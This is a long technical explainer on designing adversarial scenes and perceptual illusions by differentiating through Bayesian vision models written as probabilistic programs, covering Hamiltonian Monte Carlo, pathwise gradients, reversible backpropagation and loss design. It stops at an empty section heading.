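# Adversarial scenes that fool both a Bayesian vision model and human observers

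## Vision as inference, and what it means to fool it

Bayesian models of vision treat seeing as inferring which arrangement of objects, surfaces and light produced an image. Many different scenes can produce the same image, so the viewer needs assumptions about what the world is usually like. A scene that breaks those assumptions can lead the viewer to a wrong answer. In *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022) set out to design such scenes. They wrote small Bayesian models of vision as computer programs and used an optimiser to search for scenes that the models would misinterpret, hoping that people would misinterpret them too.

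Kersten (1997), in *Inverse 3-D graphics*, illustrates the ambiguity with a flat drawing of a wire-frame cube. Each corner of the wire object has three coordinates, $(x, y, z)$, and a projection straight onto the page keeps $x$ and $y$ but discards the depth $z$. Moving any corner nearer or farther therefore leaves the drawing unchanged. Infinitely many bent wire objects, most of them nothing like a cube, share this drawing, and Kersten asks why people see only two of them.

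Light and colour raise the same difficulty, because a white surface in dim light can send the eye exactly as much light as a dark surface in bright light. Durand's *An Invitation to Discuss Computer Depiction* reproduces a checkerboard, after an illusion by Ted Adelson, in which the white squares in a shadow have the same grey level on the page as the black squares outside it. Viewers still see white squares and black squares. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz called this kind of perception unconscious inference, and *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004) presents the Bayesian theory as a formal version of that idea.

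### Bayes' rule for scenes

Bayes' rule states how a viewer should combine assumptions with an image:

$$p(\text{scene} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{p(\text{image} \mid \text{scene})\; p(\text{scene})}{p(\text{image})}$$

A "scene" here is a list of numbers, the scene parameters, that describe the colours of surfaces, the colour and brightness of the light, the shape and position of each object, and the position of the camera. The *prior*, $p(\text{scene})$, is the probability the model gives to each scene before it sees an image. The *likelihood*, $p(\text{image} \mid \text{scene})$, is the probability of the observed image given that scene. The *posterior* is the probability the model gives to each scene after it sees the image. To get it, the model multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by $p(\text{image})$, so that the probabilities of all possible scenes add up to one.

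Take a photograph in which a sheet of paper comes out yellowish, and a viewer who considers only three explanations. The numbers are invented.

| Scene | Prior | Likelihood of a yellowish photograph | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper under a warm lamp | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 84% |
| Yellow paper in daylight | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 14% |
| White paper in daylight | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.0065 | 2% |

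White paper in daylight is the most common of the three scenes, but the photograph almost rules it out. The lamp and the yellow paper explain the photograph equally well, so their odds stay at the prior's six to one in favour of the lamp.

In a working vision model the likelihood comes from a renderer, a function $R$ that turns scene parameters $s$ into an image. With no allowance for noise, a scene would get zero likelihood if its rendering missed the observed image by the slightest shade in a single pixel. van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, recommend adding some random pixel noise to the rendering, which can stand for the imperfections of a real sensor, and Chandra and colleagues do this in their models of colour and faces. If the noise is Gaussian with width $\sigma$, then

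$$p(\text{image} \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \text{image} - R(s)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and a scene loses likelihood as the squared difference between its rendering and the image grows.

### Scenes as programs

Three scenes fit in a table, but a model in which colours, lights and positions vary continuously does not. A probabilistic program is a convenient way to write such a model. In *Probabilistic Programming*, Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues define one as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random from a distribution and condition its variables on an observation. These two operations are usually called *sample* and *observe*.

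*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a small example of inference in a probabilistic program. The program samples two fair coins and then observes that at least one is heads. Before the observation, each of the four possible outcomes has a probability of one quarter. The observation excludes every run in which both coins are tails, so the other three outcomes each have a probability of one third. This figure follows from the coins and the condition, and isn't written into the program.

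A program for vision has the same shape with more machinery in the middle. Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs*, built theirs from a random scene generator, a renderer and a noisy comparison between the rendering and the real image, and needed fewer than 20 lines of probabilistic code for each. For the sheet of paper, a sketch would run:

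```
sample light  from the usual range of lamps and daylight
sample colour from the usual range of paper colours
picture = render(light, colour)
observe photograph from Normal(picture, noise)
return colour
```

The *observe* line turns a program that produces random papers in random light into one that defines a posterior over paper colours given one particular photograph. Each *sample* line contributes a factor to the prior, and the *observe* line contributes the likelihood. Their product for any chosen light and colour is the numerator of Bayes' rule. The denominator requires a sum over every possible scene, which is usually infeasible to compute, so practical algorithms use only the numerator.

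Conditioning is less straightforward than the sketch suggests. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) shows that the standard treatment of *observe* in several major languages can give answers that make no statistical sense. In one example, a program draws $x$ from a bell curve centred on zero and then observes that $x^2$ equals 4. By symmetry, $x$ must be 2 or −2 with equal probability. Some systems fail on this program without reporting an error, and others force the user to add artificial noise to the observation, which changes the model. A vision program that demanded an exact match between rendering and photograph would have the same problem. Unlike the artificial noise in that example, pixel noise has a physical meaning, but the modeller still has to choose how much to allow.

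### Inverse rendering and its inverse

Rendering produces an image from a scene. Inverse rendering infers the scene from the image, as the paper-colour program does once it has a photograph to condition on. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) describes Bayesian vision in these terms but notes that full inverse rendering is often unnecessary, because someone driving a car or playing baseball needs only the facts that matter for the task. On this view, people do inverse rendering approximately, and when they need to. Chandra and colleagues' models each cover a single aspect of perception rather than all of sight. They specify what vision infers and leave open how the brain does it.

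A person who makes pictures faces a further problem, which is to choose an image so that a viewer who performs inverse rendering will infer what the maker wants. This is inverse inverse rendering. Chandra and colleagues credit the idea to a course on picture-making by Durand and colleagues (2002), *Perceptual and Artistic Principles for Effective Computer Depiction*, whose slides describe making pictures as the "inverse of inverse". In the essay on depiction, Durand puts it as a formula. Let $V$ be the operation that takes whatever reaches the eye to what the viewer perceives. A successful picture then satisfies

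$$V(\text{picture}) \approx V(\text{scene})$$

A line drawing can meet this condition as well as a photograph can, even though the two send very different patterns of light to the eye. Because nobody can simply run $V$ backwards, Durand treats depiction as optimisation, in which the artist makes something, looks at it and retouches it until it looks right.

Durand's formula is meant to produce a faithful impression, but the same procedure works just as well for a false one. The course slides include a corridor that Borromini built in the Palazzo Spada in Rome. The corridor is short but looks long, and its columns get smaller along its length. Visitors presumably assume the columns are all the same size, as columns in a row normally are, and interpret the shrinkage as distance. Chandra and colleagues replace the visitor with a program and the architect's judgment with gradient descent, a procedure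 that repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers in the direction that improves a score.

### What counts as a wrong answer

In machine learning, an *adversarial example* is an input that someone has optimised to make a model give a wrong output. In the classic case, someone changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network then mislabels it. This attack edits the image directly, so there may be no physical scene that would look exactly like the result. Chandra and colleagues borrow the term for their own images, but their optimiser edits the parameters of a scene, which a renderer then turns into an image. Every candidate is therefore a correct picture of some possible scene. An *adversarial scene* is a scene whose parameters someone has optimised in this way to make a vision model misread its image.

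The designer picks true parameters $s^*$, renders the image $R(s^*)$ and gives the model only the image. The designer wants the model's posterior to be what Chandra and colleagues call "confidently incorrect", meaning that it puts most of its probability on scenes that differ from $s^*$ in the property of interest, such as colour or distance.

Confidence is part of the requirement because an undecided posterior is often the right response to a poor image. Van de Meent and colleagues show results from a program that reads Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to tell people from bots. In one Captcha, noise makes it nearly impossible to tell whether the string is "aG8BPY" or "aG8RPY". The posterior reflects that doubt, so the program has not been fooled.

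"Incorrect" has a measurable meaning only because the designer knows $s^*$. Given a photograph of unknown origin, a model might report white paper under a lamp, but nobody could check that answer without a record of the paper and the light. Impossible figures, which are drawings of objects that could not exist in three dimensions, are an extreme case because no ordinary scene corresponds to them, so there are no true parameters for a posterior to miss. For a rendered image, the true parameters are known, and the error is the difference between them and the inferred ones.

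A viewer can make this kind of error without reasoning incorrectly. Suppose the photographer really did put yellow paper in daylight. The viewer in the table gives 84% to white paper under a lamp and 14% to the truth, and the arithmetic is right. Kersten and colleagues note that an ideal observer guesses best on average over all images and so will sometimes "see" illusions. Brown and Friston (2012), in *Free-Energy and Illusions*, go further and argue that illusory percepts are optimal because they are the most likely explanation of ambiguous input. A program can also go wrong because its algorithm approximates the posterior badly, but there would be little reason to expect people to share that error.

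People may not share the model's error. Anyone can check that error by comparing the posterior with $s^*$, but a scene is an illusion only if people perceive it as having properties that it lacks. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, warns that "illusion" has become hard to define as science's account of things moves away from how they look. This is less of a problem here, because we compare what people perceive with a colour or a distance that the designer set.

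An image can fool a person or a model without fooling the other. People shown the hollow inside of a mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them. The Durand course attributes this to the rarity of hollow faces. A program whose prior made hollow faces as common as ordinary ones would not have this bias. Conversely, the three-scene viewer would mistake a yellow legal pad for white paper under a lamp, but most people would recognise the pad by its ruled lines. Chandra and colleagues wanted an image that causes both errors at once. A stimulus *transfers* if it was optimised to fool one observer and also fools another, in this case a person. The optimiser has no access to human responses during optimisation, so only a test on people can establish transfer.

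For that goal, Chandra and colleagues needed a model that makes the same mistakes as people, and they wanted effects as robust as "The Dress", the 2015 photograph whose colours viewers disagree about. Neural networks are easy to fool, but the images that fool them have mostly failed to fool people under ordinary viewing. Bayesian models had a better record with known illusions. *Illusions, perception and Bayes* (Geisler and Kersten, 2002) describes one that explains a range of motion illusions as rational inferences about what in the world probably caused the movement on the retina. *Inverse Inverse Graphics* (Chandra, 2023) gives the same reason for the choice, that Bayesian models capture human intuitions better than typical neural networks do. If a person misreads a scene because of a sensible assumption about the world, a program with the same assumption should misread it too, and an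 optimiser can query the program thousands of times.

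## Computing the gradient through the model's inference

An optimiser that could only query the model would have to change the scene parameters one at a time and rerun the inference each time. Backpropagation avoids this by working backwards through a finished computation to find, in a single pass, how strongly every input affects the result. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, say this takes about twice as much compute as the computation itself, however many inputs there are.

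In the method of Chandra and colleagues, each step of the search starts with a forward pass:

```
scene parameters s
    → image x = R(s)
    → samples from the posterior given x
    → posterior mean μ
    → loss
```

The loss is a number that the designer defines so that it is low when the model gives the desired wrong answer. The backward pass multiplies three slopes:

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds} = \frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\mu}\cdot\frac{d\mu}{dx}\cdot\frac{dx}{ds}$$

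The slope of the loss follows from its formula, and $dx/ds$ comes from the renderer. The middle term, $d\mu/dx$, is how much the model's estimate changes when the image changes slightly. It is harder to compute because the model forms its estimate by drawing random samples.

### A thermometer with a known answer

Chandra and colleagues introduce the method with a problem that involves no images and can be solved by hand. The daily high temperature in San Francisco in summer follows a bell curve with a mean of 70 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. An old thermometer reports this temperature with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. Estimating the true temperature from a reading of 100 is ordinary inference. Finding the reading that would make someone conclude that the true temperature was 100 is an inverse inverse problem, with the reading in place of the image.

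Call the true temperature $t$ and the reading $m$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

$$p(t \mid m) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-70)^2}{2\cdot 5^2} - \frac{(m-t)^2}{2\cdot 2^2}\right)$$

This is another bell curve in $t$, so its mean lies at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

$$\frac{t-70}{25} = \frac{m-t}{4} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{25m + 280}{29}$$

A reading of 100 gives an estimate of $2780/29 \approx 95.86$, because the prior pulls the estimate about four degrees below the reading. For the estimate to be 100, $25m$ must equal 2620, so the thermometer must read 104.8. The formula is linear in $m$ with slope 25/29, so each extra degree on the thermometer raises the inferred temperature by about 0.86 degrees.

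Gradient descent can find the reading of 104.8 from the slope alone. Chandra and colleagues set the loss to $(\mu - 100)^2$ and use a step size of 0.1. At a reading of 100, the model's answer is 4.14 degrees too low, and the slope of the loss is $2 \times (-4.14) \times 25/29 \approx -7.13$. The optimiser raises the reading by 0.713, which raises the inferred temperature to 96.48. Each step closes about 15% of the remaining gap, so after a hundred steps about a ten-millionth of the original gap is left.

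The actual program estimates the mean from samples, as it would have to for a vision model, instead of using the formula. It returned 95.959 for the first question and 104.80379 for the second. The way the sampler works explains the size of these errors.

### Sampling with a sliding puck

Chandra and colleagues draw their samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the unknown quantity as the position of a moving object. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The height is

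$$U(t) = -\log\big[\text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}\big]$$

so probable values lie in the valleys. For the thermometer, the surface is a bowl with its lowest point at 95.86. HMC can ignore the denominator of Bayes' rule, which would shift the whole surface up or down without changing its slopes.

To produce a new sample, the algorithm gives the puck a random push, which is a momentum $p$ drawn from a bell curve. It then simulates the motion for a fixed time in small steps of size $\varepsilon$:

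$$p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,U'(t), \qquad t \leftarrow t + \varepsilon p, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,U'(t)$$

This is the leapfrog scheme. Neal shows that a more obvious method, which updates position and momentum together from their old values, sends the puck off to infinity even in a simple bowl. With the same step size, leapfrog keeps the puck close to its correct path.

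Real frictionless motion conserves the total energy, $H = U(t) + p^2/2$, but the simulation conserves it only roughly. The algorithm therefore treats the puck's final position as a proposal and accepts it with probability $\min(1, e^{H_\text{start} - H_\text{end}})$. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps the old position and counts it again. In one of Neal's examples, the energy was 0.41 too high after 25 steps, which gives a 66% chance of acceptance. This accept/reject rule, called the Metropolis–Hastings correction, ensures that the samples follow the posterior in the long run despite the simulation's errors.

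The thermometer program takes 300 steps of size 0.01 for each sample. The posterior has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/29} \approx 1.86$, and in a bowl that wide, 300 steps carry the puck through about a quarter of a full swing. Its position then depends almost entirely on the push rather than on where it started, so successive samples are nearly independent. The average of a thousand independent samples typically misses the true mean by $1.86/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.06, so the program's error of 0.10 is unremarkable. The second answer is within 0.004 of 104.8, probably because the search combines many runs of the sampler. If every step uses fresh random numbers, the errors partly cancel, and by the same arithmetic the final reading should typically be off by about 0.02.

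HMC is less reliable when the surface has several valleys. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes it as a local sampler that explores a single valley efficiently but has difficulty crossing into another. If an image has two good explanations, a sampler that starts near one may never reach the other, and its samples will then show much less uncertainty than the true posterior. A search for confidently wrong answers could exploit this flaw, which people are unlikely to share. One simple check is to restart the sampler from several scenes.

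### Differentiating a random sample

Chandra and colleagues give each random sample a slope by holding the random pushes fixed, which makes the sample an ordinary function of the observation. If the thermometer reads one degree higher, the bowl moves up the temperature scale by 25/29 of a degree, and a puck that gets the same pushes ends up higher by the same amount. The first sample's slope is slightly off because the puck's starting point doesn't move with the bowl, but with the program's settings the slope is right to within 1% from the second sample onwards. Averaging the samples' slopes then gives the slope of the posterior mean.

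Machine-learning researchers call this a pathwise gradient. Chandra and colleagues trace its use with HMC to a 2015 paper on variational inference, and say that researchers have typically used it to adjust the weights of neural networks. Their contribution was to apply it to structured programs that contain a renderer.

Automatic differentiation fails at the accept/reject step. To accept a proposal with probability $\alpha$, a program draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accepts if $u$ is below $\alpha$. Suppose a small change in the image lowers $\alpha$ from 0.66 to 0.65. The decision changes only if $u$ falls between those two values, which happens in 1% of draws, and the sample then jumps back to its old position. Automatic differentiation treats the decision the program took as fixed, so it misses the effect of these jumps on the average.

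Chandra and colleagues therefore leave the step out. Zhang, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Annealed Importance Sampling and the Perils of Gradient Noise*, had done the same in a method for estimating how well a model explains a dataset. Without the correction, the samples come from a slightly wrong distribution. For a Gaussian posterior, Robnik, Cohn-Gordon and Seljak (2024), in *Practical and Scalable Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Without the Metropolis Test*, give the error exactly. The mean stays correct, but the variance $\sigma^2$ becomes

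$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1 - \varepsilon^2/4\sigma^2}$$

For the thermometer, the missing correction makes the variance about seven parts in a million too large, so it explains none of the program's error. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.01, the variance would be about 8% too large.

A vision model's posterior is rarely Gaussian, and the guarantees are weaker for non-Gaussian distributions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Delocalization of bias in unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and underdamped Langevin*, prove limits on the bias for a broader class of distributions, but each of these has a surface with a single valley, and an ambiguous image can easily produce more than one. Chandra and colleagues call the bias slight and say that choosing the sampler's settings takes some trial and error.

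Skipping the correction can help even when nobody needs a gradient. Robnik and colleagues found that a corrected sampler needs smaller steps as the number of unknowns grows, while an uncorrected one does not. With well-chosen step sizes, the uncorrected sampler performed better on problems with up to a million variables. For illusions, the bias from skipping the correction only has to be tolerable during the search, because a sampler with the accept/reject step can check afterward whether the model really misreads the scene.

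### Running the simulation backwards

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values of the forward pass, and HMC produces many of them. A thousand samples of 300 steps each make 300,000 steps, and in a vision model with pixels, every step involves rendering a candidate scene. Chandra and colleagues used a single graphics card, but storing one 256 by 256 colour image per step would take about 236 gigabytes, and the renderer's other intermediate values would add to that.

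Their solution is to recompute these values when the backward pass needs them. A leapfrog step is easy to undo:

$$p \leftarrow p + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,U'(t), \qquad t \leftarrow t - \varepsilon p, \qquad p \leftarrow p + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,U'(t)$$

This works because each update changes either the position or the momentum, by an amount that depends only on the other. The backward pass starts at the end of a trajectory, reconstructs the previous step, uses it to update the gradient, discards it and repeats. Memory use therefore doesn't grow with the length of the trajectory, but the program has to compute every step twice. Chandra and colleagues report that each of their results takes minutes to reproduce.

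Maclaurin and colleagues devised this technique, called reversible learning, to tune the settings of neural-network training. Their main obstacle was friction. Training with momentum multiplies the velocity by a factor such as 0.9 at every step, and each multiplication loses some of the digits needed to reverse the run. They stored only the lost digits, which cut memory use by a factor of 200. Without friction, the dynamics would reverse perfectly, but the training would never converge. HMC can omit friction because a sampler is supposed to keep moving.

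HMC does lose information when each new push replaces the old momentum. A program can save the old momentum once per sample, which takes much less memory than saving 300 renderings. Zhang and colleagues replace only part of the momentum each time and recover the random part by running the random-number generator in reverse.

The backward pass also needs second derivatives, because each leapfrog step uses the slope $U'$, and the effect of the image on that step depends on how $U'$ changes. For a scene with many parameters, the full table of second derivatives would be large. Maclaurin and colleagues point out that the algorithm needs only the product of this table with a single vector, which a further round of backpropagation can compute without building the table.

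### Why the renderer has to be differentiable

The renderer appears twice in the calculation. It turns the designer's scene into an image $x$, and it also sits inside the model, where HMC renders candidate scenes and compares them with $x$. With Gaussian pixel noise of width $\sigma$, the image contributes the following slope to the surface at a candidate scene $c$:

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, J^{\top}\big(x - R(c)\big)$$

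Here $J$ measures how much each pixel of $R(c)$ changes with each scene parameter. If $J$ is zero for some parameter, the image exerts no force on the puck along that parameter's direction, no matter how badly the rendering fits the image.

Ordinary renderers have this problem with shape. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Rendering*, split the drawing of a pixel into two steps, choosing which triangle of an object's surface is visible there and computing the colour from that triangle. The colour varies smoothly with light and material, but the choice of triangle changes abruptly. In their example, a pixel lies inside a white triangle, and the scene also contains two black ones. Moving a corner of the white triangle slightly leaves the pixel white, so the slope is zero. That slope gives no indication that moving the corner far enough would turn the pixel black.

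Chandra and colleagues handled the problem differently in each of their three demonstrations. In the colour scenes, the objects and the camera stay fixed, so the visible triangle at each pixel never changes. In the table scenes, the "image" is a list of the projected positions of the tables' corners, which move smoothly. The faces change shape, so they used a renderer called Soft Rasterizer. Kato and colleagues explain that it mixes the colours of the triangles around a pixel, giving more weight to those near the pixel and near the camera. A moving edge then changes the colours gradually. The resulting pictures are a little blurred and have no shadows.

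More realistic renderers were too slow for this purpose in 2020. Kato and colleagues describe one that took between a few seconds and tens of seconds to compute the gradient of a single image. At three seconds per gradient, a single optimiser update requiring 300,000 simulation steps would take more than ten days.

### Discrete choices

Some perceptual questions have no intermediate answers. In Rubin's figure, people see either a vase or two faces in profile. A model of this figure needs a variable with two possible values, and HMC can't move between them because it needs a continuous range of values. The language that Chandra and colleagues built in 2022 did not support such two-valued variables, so it could not model Rubin's figure. They suggested building on variants of HMC that can mix discrete and continuous variables.

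The probability of each answer can still vary smoothly with the image. Suppose a small change to the drawing raises the probability of "vase" from 50% to 51%. Each sample is either "vase" or "faces", but about one in a hundred flips from "faces" to "vase". Accept/reject decisions cause the same difficulty, so a method that accounts for flips would solve both problems.

Arya, Seyer and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiating Metropolis-Hastings to Optimize Intractable Densities*, developed such a method. Chandra was one of the authors. It works on any Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which proposes a random move and then accepts or rejects it. The basic version needs no slopes, so the unknowns can be discrete. Alongside the main chain of samples $X$, the algorithm runs an alternative chain $Y$ that took the opposite decision at some step, for example by rejecting a move that $X$ accepted. That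 step's contribution to the slope is

$$W \sum_{k} \big[f(Y_k) - f(X_k)\big]$$

where $k$ counts the samples after the decision. The function $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as 1 for "vase" and 0 for "faces". The weight $W$ depends on how quickly the acceptance probability changes with the observation. The estimate therefore includes the consequences of a flip in proportion to how readily a change in the observation would cause one.

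This sum would be very noisy if the two chains moved independently. The algorithm gives them related random numbers so that they soon reach the same value and stay together, which makes every later term zero. In one example with a bell-curve target, the chains met again within about five steps. Arya and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any bounded $f$, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true slope of the sampler's expected output.

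Their first test searches for a numerical equivalent of an ambiguous figure. A measurement comes from one of three equally likely groups, with means of −2.5, 2 and 5 and a common standard deviation of 4, and the model infers which one. The optimiser took about 100 steps to find the measurement that leaves the model most uncertain. Direct calculation puts this measurement near 1.1, where no group is more than about 43% probable. In a second test, they located the critical temperature of a 12-by-12 grid of magnetic spins, which has $2^{144}$ possible states. Both searches adjusted a single number. Arya and colleagues leave images and videos to future work, and say that problems with many adjustable parameters may need a version of the method based on backpropagation and less noisy estimates.

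*Gradient Estimation via Differentiable Metropolis-Hastings* (Arya, Schauer and Seyer, 2024) proves that the estimate from a single run converges to the true slope of the posterior average as the run gets longer, which unbiasedness alone doesn't guarantee. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the run's length. The proofs require, among other things, that the posterior depends smoothly on the parameter and that separated chains meet again quickly enough.

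They also assume that the proposed moves don't depend on the parameter. HMC violates this assumption because its moves follow the gradient of the posterior, which depends on the image. One remedy is to hold the proposals fixed while differentiating, since the long-run distribution of the samples doesn't depend on how the sampler proposes its moves. The paper's two statistical examples are measuring how sensitive a body-fat model is to its prior and tuning a sampler. The body-fat model has only 13 predictors, but the estimate used four runs of 350,000 steps each. A vision model would have to render a scene at each step.

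### Reusing samples between steps

It is also possible to get the slope without differentiating the sampler at all, because the slope of a posterior mean equals a covariance under the posterior:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dm} = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(t,\; \frac{\partial \log p(m \mid t)}{\partial m}\right)$$

For the thermometer, the second quantity is $(t-m)/4$. The covariance is therefore a quarter of the posterior variance, which is $\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{100}{29} = \tfrac{25}{29}$, the same slope as before. Any sampler can supply the samples for this estimate, including one with accept/reject steps or discrete variables. But the estimate gets noisier as the number of unknowns grows, as Arya, Schauer and Seyer note of methods of this type.

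In *Efficient Stochastic Optimisation via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Cuin, Carbone and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed for sampling. They consider losses whose gradient is an average over a distribution that changes during the search. The covariance above is such an average once the mean is known. Chandra and colleagues run a new HMC simulation every time the optimiser changes the scene. But a small change to the scene usually alters the posterior only slightly, so most of the old samples remain useful. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of weighted samples, called particles. After each step of the optimiser, it moves the particles a little and adjusts their weights to fit the new posterior. When a few particles have most of the weight, it redraws the population in proportion to the weights.

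The saving depends on the optimiser taking small steps. For a bell curve of fixed width, Cuin and colleagues show that the effective number of samples falls exponentially with the square of the distance the curve moves. The first step of the thermometer search moves the posterior by about 0.6 degrees, after which 1,000 particles would be equivalent to about 900 fresh samples. The estimated slope is biased with a finite number of particles, and the convergence proof covers only an idealised version with exact averages. Most of the experiments used the method to adjust generative models to score higher on a reward. In another experiment, it restored blurred photographs more sharply than a similar method with unweighted particles.

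None of these three papers produces an illusion. The deblurring experiment comes closest to vision, but its optimiser adjusts the strength of the prior while the photograph stays fixed. Making an illusion would require adjusting the photograph instead, with the prior held fixed.

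## What the loss asks for

Chandra and colleagues used four losses, one for the thermometer and one for each of their three kinds of illusion. In all four, the model's estimate is the mean of its posterior samples, marked below with a hat. For example, $\hat c$ is the model's estimate of an eraser's true colour $c$.

### Matching a chosen answer

The thermometer loss, $(\hat t - 100)^2$, shrinks as $\hat t$ approaches 100, the target the designer chose. The same form works for images, with a list of scene parameters replacing the temperature. *MRD* (2025) applies a matching loss to vision models in general, adjusting a scene until the model's internal activations match those for a target scene. This is Durand's condition for a successful picture, with the model's activations in place of human perception.

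A matching loss doesn't depend on the true scene, so it doesn't distinguish an illusion from an image that the model interprets correctly. If the designer searches for an image from which the model infers a red eraser, the search may well end with an actual red eraser in white light. To get an illusion, the designer has to fix the true colour at something other than red or include the true scene in the loss.

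### Three ways to reward an error

For the colour scenes, Chandra and colleagues reward distance from the truth:

$$L_\text{colour} = -\lVert c_1 - \hat c_1\rVert - \lVert c_2 - \hat c_2\rVert$$

Each scene contains erasers of two colours, and each colour is three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. The minus signs turn a large error into a low loss. Errors in any direction count, including those that make a dull illusion. If the model mistakes a dark grey eraser at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) for a light grey one at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the distance is 0.69. If it mistakes a mid-grey eraser at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for a pinkish one at (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the distance is 0.4, although this mistake is closer to what happened with "The Dress".

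The loss also has no term for disagreement between viewers, which was what made that photograph striking. Chandra and colleagues expected disagreement to arise indirectly, because people differ in their assumptions about light. Viewers whose assumptions resemble the model's should make the same mistake as the model, and the others should see the true colours.

For the tables, the loss pushes the error in one direction. Let $p$ be the first table's position on the floor, measured from the centre of the scene:

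$$L_\text{table} = \lVert \hat p\rVert - \lVert p\rVert$$

The loss is negative when the model places the table closer to the centre than it really is. Chandra and colleagues describe the aim as making the table appear nearer than it is, but the formula measures distance from the centre, and the camera is 8 to 16 units from that point. Suppose the camera is 10 units from the centre. If the table is 5 units beyond the centre and the model places it 2 units beyond, the loss is $2 - 5 = -3$, and the table looks nearer to the camera, at 12 units instead of 15. If the table is 5 units in front of the centre and the model places it 2 units in front, the loss is also −3, but the table looks farther away, at 8 units instead of 5. Measuring distance from the camera would distinguish the two cases.

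The face loss compares two answers about the same object. The optimiser picks a face and a light direction, and the model sees the face lit first from that direction and then from the opposite one. If $\hat e_+$ and $\hat e_-$ are the two inferred expressions, then

$$L_\text{face} = -\lVert \hat e_+ - \hat e_-\rVert^2$$

The true expression $e$ doesn't appear here, but a low loss still guarantees an error. Write $d$ for the distance between the two answers. Going from one answer to the other by way of the truth can't be shorter than going directly, so

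$$d \;\le\; \lVert \hat e_+ - e\rVert + \lVert e - \hat e_-\rVert$$

If both errors were smaller than $d/2$, their sum would be smaller than $d$, which contradicts the inequality. So at least one answer is wrong by $d/2$ or more, but the loss doesn't determine which one. The model might be right under one light and wrong by $d$ under the other, or wrong by $d/2$ under both.

A model that inferred the same wrong expression under both lights would score zero on the face loss. Brainard and Freeman (1997) note in *Bayesian color constancy* that a viewer can likewise have perfect colour constancy with incorrect estimates, as long as the estimates don't change with the light. The face loss measures failures of constancy, while the colour loss measures failures of accuracy. A failure of constancy is easier to demonstrate to a viewer, who only has to watch the face while someone moves the lamp.

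### The right answer moves during the search

The colour and table losses contain the true scene parameters, and the optimiser is adjusting those same parameters. The gradient therefore has a term that the three-slope formula for the thermometer didn't need:

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu}\cdot\frac{d\mu}{dx}\cdot\frac{dx}{ds} \;+\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}$$

The first term changes the model's answer by changing the image. The second changes the right answer.

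Sometimes only the second term matters. For example, the brightness of a single grey surface in the image is the light times the surface's reflectance. If the light is 0.8 and the reflectance is 0.5, the image value is 0.4. Suppose the model correctly infers a reflectance of 0.5. Halving the light and doubling the reflectance leaves the image value at 0.4, so the model still infers 0.5, but the true reflectance is now 1.0 and the error has risen from 0 to 0.5.

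This can be what an illusionist should do, since it finds the unusual scene behind an ordinary image, but it can also produce trivial results. In the table scenes, doubling the size of every table, its distance from the centre and the camera's distance from the centre leaves the image unchanged. If the model correctly placed the first table 3 units from the centre before the change, it still places it there afterwards, but the true distance is now 6, so the loss has fallen from 0 to −3. Enlarging everything tenfold gives −27, and the loss can keep falling without limit. The result is an image of giant furniture that looks like normal furniture, which is a real misperception but not an interesting one. The loss as Chandra and colleagues print it has no term to prevent this, but a designer can rule it out by restricting the true tables to the range of sizes the model assumes, 0.5 to 4 units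 in each dimension.

The usual attack on a machine-learning model starts from an original input and limits how far the attacker may move from it. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, use such a limit against models that predict an outcome from a list of measurements:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert \mu(x') - G^*\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x - x'\rVert \le \epsilon$$

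Here $x$ is the original record, $x'$ is the altered one, $\mu(x')$ is the model's prediction for $x'$, and $G^*$ is the prediction the attacker wants. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the attack cut the average distance between predicted Californian house prices and the attacker's target from 2.27 to 0.36.

In classic attacks on images, the limit also justifies keeping the old label. A picture of a cat still shows a cat if the change is too small to matter. Chandra and colleagues use no original image and no limit, since they know the true scene after every step, however far the search has gone. But without a limit, the optimiser has a second way to lower the loss. The face loss avoids this problem because it doesn't include the true expression, which can affect the score only through the two images.

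### What the posterior mean leaves out

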